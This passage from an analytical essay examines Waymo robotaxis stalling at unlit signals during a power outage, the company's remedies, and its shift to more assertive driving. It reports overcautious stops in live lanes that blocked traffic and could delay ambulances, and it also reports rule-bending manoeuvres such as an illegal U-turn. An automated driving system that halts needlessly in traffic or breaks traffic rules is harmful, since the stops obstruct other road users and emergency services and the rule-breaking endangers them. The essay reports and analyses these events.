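Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. CBS News instead reports that the cars lost their mobile connection. That doesn't fit well with Waymo's account, in which the cars' requests arrived but staff could not answer them quickly enough.

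### The case for stopping, and the remedy

Waymo makes the cars wait because entering an intersection at the wrong moment could cause a crash, and remote staff usually answer promptly. Even a small reduction in crash risk can justify a wait of a few seconds. But the argument depends on how long the car waits and where. A car parked at the curb can wait safely for an hour, while one in an intersection may delay an ambulance, and that harm doesn't appear in the car's crash record. Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should count as highly automated.

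Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said cars in a marked region no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This remedy resembles conditioning, because cars that know about an outage can limit their caution to unexplained dark signals.

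The update does not address every reason a car might stop. Around the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars idling in gridlock ran out of battery power and blocked the road (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Afterwards, the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

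### More assertive robotaxis

By the time of the outage, Waymo had already made its cars more assertive in everyday traffic. The Wall Street Journal reported that the older cars would wait at a stop sign when another car arrived at the same time. One passenger had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. The newer cars will cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Waymo's Chris Ludwick said the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy streets.

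The newer driving style also drew complaints. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn. The cars also wait less at crosswalks now, which SFist notes is technically against the rules too, although many human drivers do the same.

In December, cars from this more assertive fleet then sat for minutes at unlit traffic lights. So a machine can be assertive in one situation and very cautious in another, especially if separate rules govern the two. Tests of how a car merges or passes a parked truck would not have revealed the problem with the confirmation requests.

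In these accounts, Waymo, the city, journalists and outside experts never link the stops or the change in driving style to randomized training. Waymo attributes the stops to a procedure its staff chose. The events are therefore evidence only about the consequences of caution, not evidence that wide training ranges caused it.

It is also unclear how safe the more assertive style is. Waymo reports that its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do, according to The Wall Street Journal. But the company made its cars more assertive only recently, so its overall record doesn't isolate the effect of that change. To show the effect, Waymo would have to publish rates of crashes, hard braking by following cars and blocked traffic on the same streets before and after the change.
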